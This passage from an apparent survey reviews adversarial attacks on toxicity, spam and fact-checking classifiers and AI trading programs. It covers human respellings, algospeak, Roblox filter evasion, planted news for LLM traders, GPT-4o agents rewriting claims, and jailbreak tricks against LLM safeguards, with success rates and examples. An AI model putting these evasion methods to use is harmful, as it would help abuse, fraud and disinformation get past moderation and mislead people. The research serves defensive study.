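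The comparison favours ANTHRO. All its spellings come from earlier texts, including 12.7 million news comments and about two million Reddit comments, so the test measures whether known spellings reappear in similar writing. The two sets of news comments do not overlap, which makes that half of the test fairer. Ordinary words such as "dirt" would also count in ANTHRO's favour, because people use them in comments anyway.

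The Reddit percentages for VIPER and DeepWordBug rest on only 31 spellings each. Finding none of the 31 on Reddit is compatible with a true share of up to about 9%, though the news results suggest that the share is tiny. The DeepWordBug result is evidence that people rarely use unusual look-alike characters, but it has little bearing on ordinary misspellings. Le and colleagues describe DeepWordBug as an attack that inserts look-alike characters, and 31 spellings is about one for each letter in the five words. The original method by Gao and colleagues includes swaps, insertions and deletions, which would have produced many more spellings, including some that people type by accident.

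Nearly half of ANTHRO's spellings did not appear in the news comments either. Many human alterations therefore seem to be rare or used only once, which is a problem for any filter that relies on a list of them.

### Success rates with and without normalisation

Le and colleagues attacked BERT and RoBERTa classifiers trained to detect toxic comments, hate speech and cyberbullying. They sampled 200 texts per task, repeated this three times, and counted only label changes from "abusive" to "acceptable". They also tested the attacks after three kinds of normalisation: removing accents, replacing look-alike characters and correcting spelling with a program called NeuSpell. The table averages the success rates over the three tasks.

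| Attack | BERT | BERT, all three normalisers | RoBERTa | RoBERTa, all three normalisers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ANTHRO | 75% | 63% | 85% | 84% |
| TextBugger | 83% | 69% | 79% | 64% |
| DeepWordBug | 58% | 2% | 44% | 2% |
| VIPER | 7% | 11% | over 99% | 11% |
| ANTHRO and TextBugger combined | 89% | 83% | 92% | 91% |

Normalisation made DeepWordBug and VIPER almost completely ineffective. VIPER had already failed against BERT, which strips accents by default. ANTHRO lost only about one point on RoBERTa, which Le and colleagues attribute to the variety of human spellings. NeuSpell was trained on common misspellings and random letter changes. An attack that tries many candidate spellings needs only one that NeuSpell cannot correct.

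Capital letters probably explain part of ANTHRO's advantage. It is the only one of the four attacks that changes them, and RoBERTa treats "democRATs" and "democrats" as different words. The version of BERT in this test ignores capitals, and against it ANTHRO did slightly worse than TextBugger, with and without the normalisers. Lowercasing all text would be a simple countermeasure, but Le and colleagues do not report trying it with RoBERTa.

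The success rates of 83% and 91% in the paper's abstract are for the combined attack, which can use either human spellings or TextBugger's edits, not for ANTHRO alone.

### Which spellings looked human

Le and colleagues compared the readability and naturalness of ANTHRO's and TextBugger's edits, using toxic comments on which both had fooled BERT. Online workers and professional annotators saw both altered versions beside the original. They chose which altered version better preserved the meaning and, in a separate task, which one a person was more likely to have written.

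On a scale where 0.5 means no preference and 1 means everyone chose ANTHRO, the workers averaged 0.82 for meaning and 0.71 for human authorship, and the professionals averaged 0.75 and 0.70. Each average comes from only about 40 to 50 judgements, but the two groups agreed closely.

The annotators said that spellings such as "stuupid" and "ign0rant" looked like genuine typos or like things they had seen on Reddit and YouTube, while "sutpid" and "ignorajt" did not. Some searched Reddit to check. This is direct evidence that the kind of misspelling matters in informal text, which the naturalness studies on film reviews could not provide. But the annotators only compared two attacks with each other, so the test did not measure how often either would pass for an ordinary comment.

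### The same spellings with and without a search

Le and colleagues collected a second set of human spellings from the 34 million news comments and used it to alter training examples. Training BERT further on these examples cut ANTHRO's average success rate from 75% to 35%. A model that read only the sound codes lowered it to 10%, but this was almost guaranteed because ANTHRO chooses spellings that keep the code. TextBugger's edits often change the code, and the combined attack still succeeded against the sound-based model on 86% of toxic comments and 92% of the cyberbullying texts.

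Le and colleagues also tested Perspective, a service from Google and its sister organisation Jigsaw that scores comments for toxicity, on 200 toxic comments. They report its "precision", which presumably means the share it recognised as toxic, since the set had no harmless comments. Precision was 95% on the original comments, 90% when a program gave human spellings to a random quarter of the words, 82% when it altered half the words, and 12% under the combined attack.

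Human spellings alone therefore did modest damage, even at a density few people would use. The combined attack could also use TextBugger's edits, but most of the difference probably comes from the search, which relies on scores that someone typing a comment cannot see. ANTHRO's spellings are realistic, but the way it chooses them is much less so.

### Altering only the most important word

However, people who want to get an insult past a filter can guess which word is the problem, so they alter that word rather than a random one. Ye and colleagues came closer to this behavior in NoisyHate, a test set of toxic comments with one altered word each.

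The researchers used a BERT classifier to find the word in each Civil Comments comment that most affected its classification. They replaced that word with a spelling from ANTHRO, without testing which spelling would most disrupt the classifier. Five online workers then judged whether each spelling was a believable substitute. Excluding cases where workers could not find the altered word, they approved the substitutes in 1,339 of 1,707 comments. Spellings that used capitals to add a meaning had the highest approval rate, at 89%. The workers rejected more than 30% of the spellings that dropped letters or replaced them with symbols, perhaps because both changes remove letters that a reader needs.

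Perspective recognised 81.4% of the original comments as toxic, the lowest share of any system, and 67.2% of the altered ones, the highest share. A RoBERTa classifier built for tweets recognised 91.5% of the originals but fewer of the altered comments than BERT, which recognised 55.7%. Respelling a single word therefore lowered the RoBERTa classifier's accuracy by more than 35 points, without any search for the best spelling.

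These figures probably overstate the effect of altering one word in a typical comment. The researchers kept only comments in which one word strongly affected BERT's classification, so they left out many comments that are abusive in several places. NoisyHate is also less natural than its description suggests. People invented the spellings, but a program inserted them into other people's comments. The researchers had already removed special characters and discarded comments with non-standard words.

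Of the spelling correctors, Google's search suggestions restored the most altered words overall, 75.5%, but only 32% of the words with symbols. Pyspellchecker, a simple Python program, restored 81% of the words with symbols. NeuSpell, which Le and colleagues had used as a normaliser, restored 58% of all the words and 29% of the stretched ones.

### The argument for simple edits

Two years before ANTHRO, Eger and Benz (2020), in *From Hero to Zéroe*, argued that researchers were studying the wrong kind of attack. To find a synonym that fools a classifier, a social media user would need to know the model's training data or inner workings, or be able to query it without limit. Eger and Benz thought the user would more likely insert an underscore, misspell a name or write a word as it sounds.

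Eger and Benz's benchmark, Zéroe, contains ten ways of altering words. Some come from research on what people can still read, such as shuffling the inner letters of a word or removing its vowels. Others add typos, remove spaces, or substitute sound-alike spellings or look-alike characters. Eger and Benz applied each edit to 20%, 50% or 80% of the words and tested RoBERTa on grammar tagging, inference and toxic comment detection.

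Look-alike characters and inserted symbols did the most harm. On toxic comments, inserted symbols lowered the score by 30 points at the heaviest setting, but by relatively little at the lighter ones. Sound-alike spellings did the least harm, lowering scores by at most ten points on any task, partly because the program that generated them often returned the original word.

This ranking does not match what people use. Zéroe's look-alike attack closely resembles VIPER, whose spellings almost never appeared in the comments that Le and colleagues searched, while sound-alike spellings are common. Eger and Benz were right to look at simple edits, but people don't make every kind of edit they can read, and hardly anyone alters half the words in a post.

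Training on informal writing may help protect a classifier. Typing slips, missing spaces and real human errors harmed RoBERTa less on toxic comments than on the other two tasks, though the comparison is rough because the tasks use different scoring methods. Eger and Benz suggest that the comments used for training already contained many such errors. When they trained RoBERTa on all the edits except the one being tested, it recovered an average of nine points on toxic comments, compared with 12 when it trained on the tested edit.

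### Algospeak

People do replace whole words online, although Eger and Benz doubted that users would search for synonyms. *Algospeak* is wording that people use to keep automated moderation from recognising a topic. *Stronger Together* (2025) gives the examples "unalive" for "kill" or "suicide", "seggs" for "sex" and "opposite of love" for "hate". TextFooler would be unlikely to pick the first or third, because it looks for words that ordinary text uses in similar ways. "Corn" for "porn" is an even clearer case, because it works only if viewers know the convention, and a program that checks for similar meaning would reject it.

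Many people who write this way are not trying to post anything abusive. For *How Algorithm Awareness Impacts Algospeak Use on TikTok*, Klug, Steen and Yurechko (2023) interviewed TikTok creators, who used algospeak to avoid unjust penalties for posting about harmless subjects that TikTok seemed not to want. This helped, but it often made it harder to produce good videos. In the threat models of attack papers, a person who evades a filter is an adversary and the filter's original verdict is correct. That does not describe a sex educator who writes "seggs" because the filter would wrongly flag "sex".

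Users also don't always know whether a word is risky. *Among the New Words*, a column in the journal *American Speech*, describes people who avoid words "just in case" because they assume a platform has banned them. Zhao (2026), in *Altering Words to Evade Perceived Moderation*, measured this caution in 200,913 Chinese videos that retell film plots. The videos came from 96 YouTube channels, 73 of which also posted on Douyin, the Chinese counterpart of TikTok. Zhao extracted the captions, used a language model to find Chinese characters that the creators had replaced with Latin letters, and checked the results by hand, which left a final list of 2,067 altered terms.

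About 80% of the creators altered words. Terms for violence and crime were frequent targets, but so were harmless words such as "first" and "most", apparently because Chinese advertising law forbids absolute claims. In videos with embedded advertisements, creators altered more words on a few topics with explicit warnings and fewer on others. Zhao concludes that people respond more to what they believe about moderation than to what platforms actually remove. However, the study had no access to Douyin's decisions and used two commercial sensitivity checkers as a guide. The 80% probably doesn't apply to Chinese videos in general, because film summaries are full of violence. It may also be too low, because the count leaves out emoji, euphemisms and missing words.

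The ways people can disguise words depend on the writing system. *Countering Malicious Content Moderation Evasion in Online Social Networks* (2022) lists disguises for the Spanish word "vacuna" (vaccine), including "v4cun4" and "nacuva", which rearranges its consonants. *Obfuscation Rules for Detecting and Detoxifying Korean Toxicity* (2025) uses a separate set of rules for Korean. ANTHRO's sound code works only for English. *Algospeak as Register-Potential* (2026) reports that people on TikTok also disguise what they say aloud and show on screen. A classifier that reads only text would miss both.

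### Hiding from the filter without losing the reader

A coded word is useless if the intended readers don't understand it. Fillies, Robertson and Hancock (2026), in *Algospeak, Hiding in the Open*, express this as a trade-off. Let d be the amount of alteration, U(d) the share of readers who still understand the message, and D(d) the chance that a filter detects it. The writer's best choice is the value of d that makes

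U(d) × (1 − D(d))

as large as possible. An attack success rate measures only the second factor.

Fillies and colleagues wrote 20 false sentences about Covid-19 and used seven strategies to alter up to about half the words in each, starting with the most important. They then asked seven language models, ranging from Llama 3.1 with eight billion parameters to Claude Sonnet 4.5, whether each of the 700 altered sentences contained misinformation.

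Replacing letters with digits or symbols hardly helped sentences evade detection. At the heaviest setting, most models still caught more than half of them. Sound-alike spellings such as "Kovit" were about as ineffective. Code words worked much better, and with three in a sentence, six of the seven models missed at least half of the sentences. These results differ sharply from those of BERT and RoBERTa on human spellings, and suggest that simple respelling is less useful against newer models. But the experiment used only 20 sentences on one subject and did not include a search for the most damaging spelling.

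The code words also made the message hard for the models to understand. GPT-4o-mini interpreted a single code word correctly only 40% of the time, and one or two code words were enough to bring every model's accuracy below 50%. By this measure, most readers would not have understood a writer who used enough code words to escape the filter.

People might understand the altered words much better or much worse than the models did, since the study used no human readers. The researchers also invented the code words, so nobody could already have known them. "Unalive" is useful because millions of viewers have learned it, but models can learn it from the same posts. Respelling a word as another real word, as in "corn" for "porn", was a better compromise between escaping detection and staying understandable. With four of the seven models, half of these sentences escaped detection before the model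 lost the meaning of half the altered words.

Codes also stop working over time. In 2022, Ye and colleagues retested some older attacks on Perspective. Changing "idiot" to "idiiot" had lowered a comment's toxicity score from 0.84 to 0.20 in the original experiment, but the altered comment scored 0.88 when retested. "The platform learns," Klug told journalism.co.uk in *Euphemisms and alternative spellings of sex and drugs*, and users then move to new codes.

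### What people do after a filter blocks them

The clearest record of deliberate evasion comes from the game platform Roblox, which replaces blocked words with "###" before a message appears. For *An Evaluation of Chat Safety Moderations in Roblox*, Kaushik and colleagues (2026) recorded about two million chat messages from public servers of four games. To study evasion, they read 12,612 messages from 94 users whose messages the filter had blocked before.

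These users changed their wording after a block and refined it over later messages. They tried other spellings, code words and digits in place of letters, and they sent messages to test what the filter would allow. They also split phrases across several messages so that no single one contained the whole phrase. None of the recipes in the earlier experiments does this, because each one attacks a single text.

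These users have decision-based access and a very small query budget, because every attempt is a real message that other players may read. Unlike TextFooler, they already know which word is likely to be the problem and what their friends will understand, which makes up for these limits.

The study does not show how common evasion is among all players, because the researchers chose users with a record of blocked messages. It may also have missed some of the smallest spelling changes, because the program that turned video recordings into text removed messages more than 85% similar to others. Two attempts at a 20-letter message that differ by one letter are 95% similar.

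### Evasion, emphasis, play and dialect

Readers can seldom tell from an altered spelling why someone wrote it. *CRYPTEXT* (Le, Ye and colleagues, 2023) extended ANTHRO into a searchable database of more than two million distinct words and spellings, grouped under about 400,000 sounds and updated from Reddit and Twitter. The database contains "suic1de", which looks like an attempt to avoid a filter, and "democRATs", apparently written that way for emphasis.

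The database offers some evidence that altered spellings express attitudes. Among tweets from November 2021, 67% of those found by searching for "democrats" were negative, compared with 87% when the search also included altered spellings. The figure rose from 66% to 84% for "republicans" and from 46% to 61% for "vaccine". People had little reason to hide the names of the two main American parties from a filter, so many of these spellings were probably insults or jokes. Some of the "vaccine" spellings may have been meant to evade moderation, since platforms moderated claims about vaccines.

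Le and colleagues suggest that a moderation system could treat altered spellings as a sign of adversarial behaviour. That would catch some evaders, but also many people who are joking, and possibly people who spell words as they pronounce them. *Language, Place, and Social Media* (2026), a study of New Zealand dialect online, lists algospeak among the complications for research on social media language because it can look so similar to regional spelling. Spellings that began as evasion may also lose that purpose. Calhoun and Fawcett (2023), in *They Edited Out her Nip Nops*, found that TikTok users had begun to disguise words in videos at little risk of removal, to be creative, comment on society or show political allegiance.

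Not all of the 600,000 spellings in ANTHRO are therefore attempts at evasion, and neither ANTHRO nor CrypText records the writers' reasons. Other evidence can separate the motives better. In Zhao's videos, the narrator usually speaks the word that the caption disguises, so the creator clearly isn't hiding it from the audience. On Roblox, a new spelling that appears just after a block is much more likely to be evasion than the same spelling from someone the filter has never stopped.

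## Experiments that give the attacker realistic goals and limits

The Roblox players who reworded blocked messages had a definite goal, a few tries and no confidence scores. Few attack papers describe their imagined attacker in that much detail. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) objected to the same omission in work on image classifiers and argued that researchers who call something a security threat should name at least one real system that somebody would want to attack in that way. Without such an example, it is hard to say which limits on the attacker are realistic.

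### What the attacker is free to submit

Most attack experiments hand the attacker a text from a test set and allow small changes to it. Real attackers often have more freedom. Gilmer and colleagues distinguish five levels:

| What the attacker may submit | Example |
|---|---|
| A given input with a change nobody could notice | none that they found convincing |
| A given input with any change that keeps its content | an illegal stream of a boxing match, cropped to get past a copyright detector |
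| Any input that does not look suspicious | a harmless-sounding recording that gives a voice assistant a command |
| Any input with a certain content | a spam email that delivers its advertisement |
| Anything at all | whatever unlocks a stolen phone that uses face recognition |

Subtle changes can help an attacker escape detection for longer or deny the attack more easily. But viewers of an illegal stream want the attacker to succeed, so they will accept a badly cropped picture.

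Someone who sends spam or abuse can usually write any text that carries the message. A spammer can write a new advertisement or put the words in an image. An attacker can also submit ordinary, unaltered texts until the classifier makes a mistake, which Gilmer and colleagues call the test set attack. A defence that resists small perturbations but makes more mistakes on ordinary texts therefore helps this attacker.

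### Four assumptions and four purposes

Chen, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *Why Should Adversarial Perturbations be Imperceptible?*, made a similar case about text. They accept that altered texts can reveal security problems, test how a model copes with unusual input from ordinary users, help explain a model's decisions, or serve as extra training examples. But they argue that researchers mix these purposes up. Small, fluent changes are desirable in training examples, but a person evading a filter may not need them. Of the eleven earlier attack papers in their survey, only three tested a security task, such as detecting fake news or hate speech.

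Chen and colleagues reject four assumptions about people who attack real systems:

- **The attacker sees confidence scores.** Someone who posts abuse learns only whether the post gets through.
- **The change must be hard to notice.** The writer wants to pass the filter and deliver the insult, and readers can see the alteration without any harm to either aim.
- **The attacker can afford hundreds of queries.** So many attempts on a single message are unlikely in practice.
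- **The attacker is an expert.** Anyone can post, and people who evade filters tend to use simple tricks.

As evidence for the last point, they show five altered posts from Chinese social media and cite a security study of images used in illicit online advertising. These examples confirm that people use simple tricks, but they don't show that few of those people are experts.

### AdvBench: the same attacks with only a verdict to go on

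Chen and colleagues then assembled AdvBench, which contains ten text datasets for five tasks: detecting unreliable news, fake reviews, abuse, spam and sensitive information. They trained BERT on each dataset and attacked it with five published methods, each with access only to the classifier's predicted labels.

They also built a simple rule-based attack called ROCKET. Some of its rules make small random changes inside words, such as adding a symbol or dropping a letter. Another adds harmless words before or after the text. The rules come from real users' posts, practitioners' experience, research papers, reports on attack competitions and the researchers' intuition.

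The table shows success rates on six of the collections, with average queries per text in brackets. The DeepWordBug results are for the stronger of its two settings.

| Collection | Average words | TextFooler | BERT-Attack | DeepWordBug | ROCKET |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful and offensive tweets | 14 | 10.4% (78) | 56.8% (139) | 85.4% (22) | 72.4% (18) |
| Toxic Wikipedia comments | about 60 | 12.5% (202) | 40.4% (451) | 57.6% (46) | 64.2% (79) |
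| Computer-written reviews | 67 | 18.2% (360) | 94.6% (401) | 68.8% (75) | 97.2% (37) |
| Reviews without a verified purchase | 100 | 9.0% (740) | 43.0% (1,625) | 12.4% (162) | 38.7% (219) |
| Unreliable news | about 500 | 0.4% (1,294) | 7.0% (3,967) | 0.2% (287) | 7.2% (300) |
| Spam email (Enron) | 311 | 0.1% (682) | 1.4% (2,955) | 0.0% (182) | 6.5% (57) |

The tweets appear to be the same collection that Asthana and colleagues called Hatebase, since the average length and the share of abusive posts match. TextFooler succeeded on 83% of the tweets in their experiment, where it had access to confidence scores, but on only 10.4% here, where it had just the predicted labels. The classifiers and software also differ, but the lack of scores is probably the main reason for the drop, because without them TextFooler can hardly rank the words or compare candidate synonyms.

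The comparison is also less fair than it looks, because TextFooler ran without the scores it needs. Other researchers have designed attacks that need only the verdict, and Chen and colleagues include one in their survey, but they did not run it on AdvBench. Their results show that score-based attacks depend heavily on scores, but not that simple rules beat the best methods an expert could use.

Nearly every attack failed on unreliable news and spam. No attack had a success rate above 2.2% on the second spam collection. The only clear exception was satirical news, where BERT-Attack reached 30.6% after an average of more than 5,000 queries. These texts are hundreds of words long, so changing a few words leaves most of the evidence for the correct label intact.

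The news collections may also be unusually easy to classify. In the collection shown in the table, the trusted articles come from news agencies and the untrusted ones from a few sources, including the satirical newspaper *The Onion*. A classifier could learn to recognise those sources' style, which is present throughout an article. The low success rates are therefore weak evidence that a spam filter or fake news detector in real use would be safe.

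### How much abuse survived the attack

DeepWordBug fooled the classifier on more tweets than ROCKET did, but it damaged the message more. For the abuse and fake review tasks, three people compared altered texts with the originals and scored how much of the harmful meaning remained, from 0 (none) to 2 (all). Each score below is an average over 100 texts.

| Attack | Abuse | Fake reviews |
|---|---|---|
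| ROCKET | 1.98 | 1.78 |
| DeepWordBug, weaker setting | 1.45 | 2.00 |
| DeepWordBug, stronger setting | 1.03 | 2.00 |
| TextFooler | 0.87 | 1.71 |
| BERT-Attack | 0.35 | 0.45 |

BERT-Attack's success rate on the tweets was 56.8%, but its score suggests that most of the tweets that got past the classifier were no longer abusive. The fake review scores need more careful interpretation because they don't measure whether shoppers would believe the reviews. An untrue review can keep its message and still look so odd that no shopper would believe it.

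Chen and colleagues also tried a defence that replaces suspiciously rare words with more common ones. On the tweets, it restored the correct classification for 85% of TextFooler's successful attacks, 17% of BERT-Attack's, 13% of ROCKET's and 1% of DeepWordBug's at its stronger setting. The defence targets word replacement, so its failure against misspellings is unsurprising. But a platform that chose it for its results against TextFooler would have little protection against the edits people actually make.

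### Is the simple attack realistic?

On the tweets, ROCKET added 180 repetitions of one harmless word to messages that average 14 words. The typical altered tweet differs from the original by 1,083 characters, nearly four times Twitter's standard limit of 280, so most were too long to post as ordinary tweets. Chen and colleagues do not report how well the misspellings work without the padding, so the 72.4% is weak evidence of what a Twitter user could achieve.

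The padding probably also explains why a language model rated ROCKET's altered tweets as more fluent than the originals, since the same word repeated 180 times is very easy to predict. This is a simpler explanation than the one suggested by the researchers, who were surprised by the result and suspected that the model's training text contained a lot of informal writing. The rating improved most on the two collections with 180 repetitions and got worse on the two review collections, where ROCKET added only 11 words.

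ROCKET's misspellings are random, like many of the TextBugger edits that Le and colleagues failed to find in news comments. Choosing the padding also takes some expertise. The researchers counted which words were more common in harmless texts, and someone without a labelled collection would have to guess. The attack is easier to carry out than TextFooler, but it is still a program that experts tuned for each task.

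Even 18 queries may be too many. As on Roblox, each one is a real message, and Gilmer and colleagues point out that a site might ban someone after a single prohibited upload. A person who just wants to get some abuse online could do nearly as well with the test set attack. The tweet classifier was 95.7% accurate. If it misses 4.3% of abusive tweets and its errors are independent, the chance that at least one of 18 different unaltered tweets gets through is

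1 − 0.957¹⁸ ≈ 0.55

This figure is rough because the classifier's error rate on abusive tweets may differ from its overall rate. ROCKET does better, at 72.4%, and gets a particular message past the classifier. That matters much less to a troll than to someone who wants to insult a certain person in certain words.

### Replies to the critics

Chen and colleagues concede that fluency helps spam and fake news. A fake review is useless unless shoppers believe it, so sounding unnatural, as people said many altered film reviews did, would be a real handicap. The argument that attacks need not be subtle is therefore strongest for abusive messages.

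It has also become harder to argue that attackers lack expertise. Chen and colleagues ran the published attacks with OpenAttack, a free toolkit, and anyone who can run a short program can use TextFooler the same way. But a toolkit doesn't supply confidence scores, which an attacker can get only from a private copy of the classifier or from a scoring service like the commercial ones that TextBugger targeted. If a website relies on a service that outsiders can also use, a writer can test drafts on that service before posting.

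Another reply is that a worst-case test can be useful even if no attacker would ever run it. Ian Goodfellow, who co-wrote the paper by Gilmer and colleagues, disagreed with his co-authors about how to weigh errors. He thought that some errors matter more than their frequency suggests, because they are easy to find and repeat or because many models share them. How much accuracy on ordinary inputs to give up for protection depends on how often attacks occur. In an image experiment that Gilmer and colleagues reproduce, a defended classifier was the better choice only if attackers supplied at least 7.1% of the inputs.

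Chen and colleagues answer that developers testing their own model should use white-box attacks, because they can look inside it. On this view, score-based attacks suit neither attackers nor developers, because they assume more access than a realistic attacker has and less than a developer has. But many companies rent models whose internals they cannot see, and they can use a score-based attack to compare those models with their own. Such an attack measures how fragile a classifier is but doesn't predict how often people will get past it.

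### One changed word in a stock tweet

Attackers have a better reason to be subtle in financial markets. People have used false reports to move share prices, sometimes for profit. An article from the University of Colorado Boulder (2025) describes a false report about the company Farmland Partners, created by people who had already bet that its shares would fall. Some trading programs now read social media, so an attacker might try to mislead the program without alarming human traders.

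*A Word is Worth A Thousand Dollars* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2022) attacks three models that use past prices and tweets to predict whether a share price will rise or fall. An attacker cannot edit other people's tweets, so the method copies a real one, changes a word and posts the result as a quote tweet, which repeats another user's message. In one example, a tweet said a mining company's details were "expected to be filled in on Tuesday". Adding a copy with "exercised" in place of "filled" changed the forecast from a rise to a fall.

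With one added tweet and one replaced word, the attack changed between 12% and 20% of the forecasts that had been correct. Random replacements changed 5% to 12%. In a trading simulation with one of the models, an investor who started with $10,000 lost an additional $3,200 over about two years because of the attack.

The tweet must look relevant enough for the trading software to collect it and ordinary enough for traders and Twitter's moderators to ignore it. But Xie and colleagues report no human ratings of the tweets, and many of their examples read strangely. "Mover and Shakers" became "Shoulder and Shakers", and a price move that seemed "unlikely at moment" became "unlikely at playday". Readers of stock tweets might take these for mistakes by a careless user or a bot, but they might also notice that the rest of the text is an exact copy of the original.

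The attack also assumes a great deal of access. It uses gradients, which measure how the model's output responds to small changes in its input, and computing them requires the model's internals. The attacker must know which other tweets the model will process that day, and the investor's software must collect the attacker's tweet. IBM Research's *Manipulating stock prices with an adversarial tweet* quotes Dakuo Wang, one of the researchers, as saying that a manipulator needs no access to an investor's model or data, but the experiment does not show this. An outsider would have to develop the tweet on a substitute model and hope that it also fooled the real one, and the paper leaves such black-box attacks to future work.

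In *Adversarial News and Lost Profits*, Rizvani, Apruzzese and Laskov (2026) put look-alike letters and hidden text in news headlines, so that a person sees a normal headline but a language model receives different text. According to *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), a survey of trading programs built on language models, altering a single day's headlines lowered annual returns by 3.67 percentage points on average and by up to 17.7. The attacker has good reason to hide the change, because a trader who noticed it could overrule the program.

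### When a plain lie works better

An attacker may not need to disguise anything. In *Fake News, Real Crashes*, Wang and Saxena (2026) gave their attacker only a public social media account. The target was a trading program built on GPT-4o-mini, which read market data and news about 15 American companies and decided whether to buy, sell or hold. Fabricated items changed its decision in 62% of trials. Two reports of about 30 words, one announcing a chief executive's arrest, changed it for all 15 companies every time. The researchers wrote these items in advance, without querying the program.

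Gilmer and colleagues had this kind of freedom in mind when they warned against assuming that attackers start from a given input. A false report that the chief executive has been arrested is not strictly an adversarial example, since selling would be reasonable if the report were true. But it gets the attacker the same result with far less work than searching for the right synonym.

The way a report is written still affects whether the attack succeeds. When Wang and Saxena removed signs of credibility, such as a named source, the success rate of one item fell from 100% to zero, although its claim stayed the same. Larger models were also vulnerable. False factual reports succeeded 93% of the time against GPT-4o, and GPT-5 did no better.

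These results overstate how easily a stranger could influence a real portfolio. Wang and Saxena inserted each item directly into the news that the program read, so they did not measure how often a post from an unknown account would reach the program. Their main target was also deliberately simple, making one call to the model per decision. In a version where several models passed their analysis to a central one, the success rate fell to 9%.

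### Rewriting by language-model agents

Language models have weakened two of the assumptions that Chen and colleagues criticised. In 2022, finding a convincing rewording took expertise and hundreds of queries. In *Agentic Adversarial Rewriting Exposes Architectural Vulnerabilities in Black-Box NLP Pipelines*, Bethany, Choo and colleagues (2026) attacked systems that check a claim by searching for evidence and then asking a language model whether the evidence supports it. Their attacker saw only the systems' verdicts and could make at most ten queries per text.

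The attack uses two copies of GPT-4o. One rewrites the claim, and automatic checks test whether the rewrite is coherent and keeps the original meaning. If the rewrite fails those checks or the fact-checker still gives the right verdict, the other copy uses the previous attempts to revise the instructions for the next one. The researchers tested the attack on 500 political statements from the fact-checking website PolitiFact.

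| Fact-checking system | One model rewrites, instructions fixed | Second model revises the instructions | After text simplification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verifact | 36% | 40% | 21% |
| ICL | 20% | 30% | 11% |
| Perplexity | 15% | 20% | 10% |

The first column of results is the most relevant to an attacker without expertise, who could do nearly the same thing by asking a chatbot for ten rewordings and trying each one. The second model added four to ten points. The last column shows the full attack's success after the researchers had another model put each rewritten claim into plainer language.

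TextFooler, DeepWordBug and two other older attacks never exceeded 3.9% on these three systems. Bethany and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is uneven. The older attacks need confidence scores, so they used a substitute classifier, while the new attack used the real target's decisions.

The full attack would cost $0.30 to $0.50 per claim, or $300 to $500 for a thousand claims. An organised disinformation campaign could easily afford that. Sending a different spam message to each of a million people would be expensive at that rate, although a spammer could reuse one successful wording. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and a current model would probably need fewer attempts.

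The success rates may include many invalid attacks. Successful rewrites used more hedging words such as "might", "reportedly" and "potentially". These words can turn a false statement that something happened into a defensible statement that it reportedly happened, and the system is then right to change its verdict. The researchers used people's judgements to set the thresholds for their similarity checks, but nobody rated the successful rewrites.

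The rewrites were also longer than the originals and much harder to read, at about college level. Such prose might suit a press release, but it would stand out among replies that use "ngl" and "lol". Bethany and colleagues did not ask their attacker to imitate informal posts, so the experiment does not show whether a rewrite can fool the checker and still pass for an ordinary post.

A commercial model may refuse to help with openly hateful text. Becker, Jongen and colleagues (2026), in *HateBench in the Era of Safer LLMs*, asked nine models for statements about 34 social groups, using neutral, positive and hateful prompts, some of which included known tricks for getting round safeguards. Two newer OpenAI models, GPT-5-nano and GPT-OSS, produced no hate speech. Mistral-7B-Instruct, a small model that anyone can download, produced 1,253 hateful texts in 1,836 attempts. Refusals by the big companies'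 models therefore hinder an attacker only a little. Most people don't need a language model to write abuse anyway, since they can respell the insult themselves.

The table applies the four assumptions, and a fifth that Gilmer and colleagues question, to four kinds of attacker. The entries for spam and fake reviews are based more on reasoning about the attacker's position than on experiments, because AdvBench did not include a deployed filter.

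| Assumption | Hate speech | Spam | Fake reviews | Market manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The attacker sees confidence scores | Rarely, unless the site uses a scoring service open to outsiders | Not from the recipient's filter, but perhaps from a private copy | Rarely | No; a private trading program shows outsiders neither scores nor verdicts |
| The change must be hard to notice | No; readers only have to understand the abuse | Partly; a scam has to look genuine, a crude advertisement does not | Yes; shoppers have to believe the review | Yes for an altered headline or tweet; invented news only has to be believable |
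| The attacker can afford hundreds of queries | No; every try is a post that could lead to a ban | Probably; a spammer can send messages to test accounts | Doubtful; every try means submitting another review | Only on a private copy, and invented news may need none |
| The attacker is an expert | No | Sometimes; the profits can pay for expertise | Less often, now that language models can write reviews | Yes for a one-word change, no for invented news |
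| The attacker starts from a given text | No, though the writer may want to keep a particular insult | No | No | Only when altering an existing tweet or headline |

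## Tests against moderation systems in use

Most of the attacks described so far targeted classifiers that researchers had trained themselves. A filter in daily use may respond differently, because its owner can retrain it at any time and may combine it with other checks. Perspective, the toxicity scoring service from Google and Jigsaw, is among the working filters that outsiders have tested most often. It opened in 2017 with a public website where anyone could type a phrase and see its score.

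### The first tests of Perspective

*Deceiving Google's Perspective API Built for Detecting Toxic Comments* (Hosseini, Kannan and colleagues, 2017) tested nine insulting phrases that the API's website offered as examples. The phrases scored between 79% and 91% for toxicity. After the researchers misspelled the insults or put dots or spaces inside them, the scores fell to between 2% and 20%. Changing "It's stupid and wrong" to "It's stuipd and wrong" cut the score from 89% to 17%.

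These examples don't show how often the attack succeeds, because the published list contains only changes that worked. The attacker is assumed to try one change after another until the score drops. Perspective was more robust to random misspellings. But a misspelling that worked in one phrase was likely to work in others, so people could share and reuse it without searching. It could also stop working for everyone at once, as "idiiot" had by the time Ye and colleagues retested it in 2022.

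The researchers also added "not" to each insult. "You're not an idiot" still scored 73%, and none of the nine negated phrases scored below 65%. Perspective seems to have relied heavily on particular words, which would explain both kinds of error.

In 2018, TextBugger's developers tested their automated search against commercial services. On Wikipedia comments, it changed Perspective's answer 60% of the time by altering about 6% of the words, compared with 34% of the time for DeepWordBug. TextBugger did better against sentiment analysis services, succeeding on IMDB film reviews 70% of the time against Google's, 97% against IBM's, and 100% against Microsoft's and Amazon's.

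The reviews and comments were tested on different services, so this result doesn't establish that reviews are easier to attack. Perspective also had an advantage because it had probably learned from text very similar to the comments. They came from a collection released for a competition that Jigsaw ran, and Perspective classified 98.7% of them correctly before the attack.

TextBugger needed Perspective's scores to guide its search. Its developers also altered comments using three simple classifiers of their own, then sent them to Perspective, which misclassified between 23% and 38% of them. This test better indicates what an attacker could achieve without access to the target's scores, although the attacker would still need a private classifier and labelled data to train it.

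### A filter that kept changing

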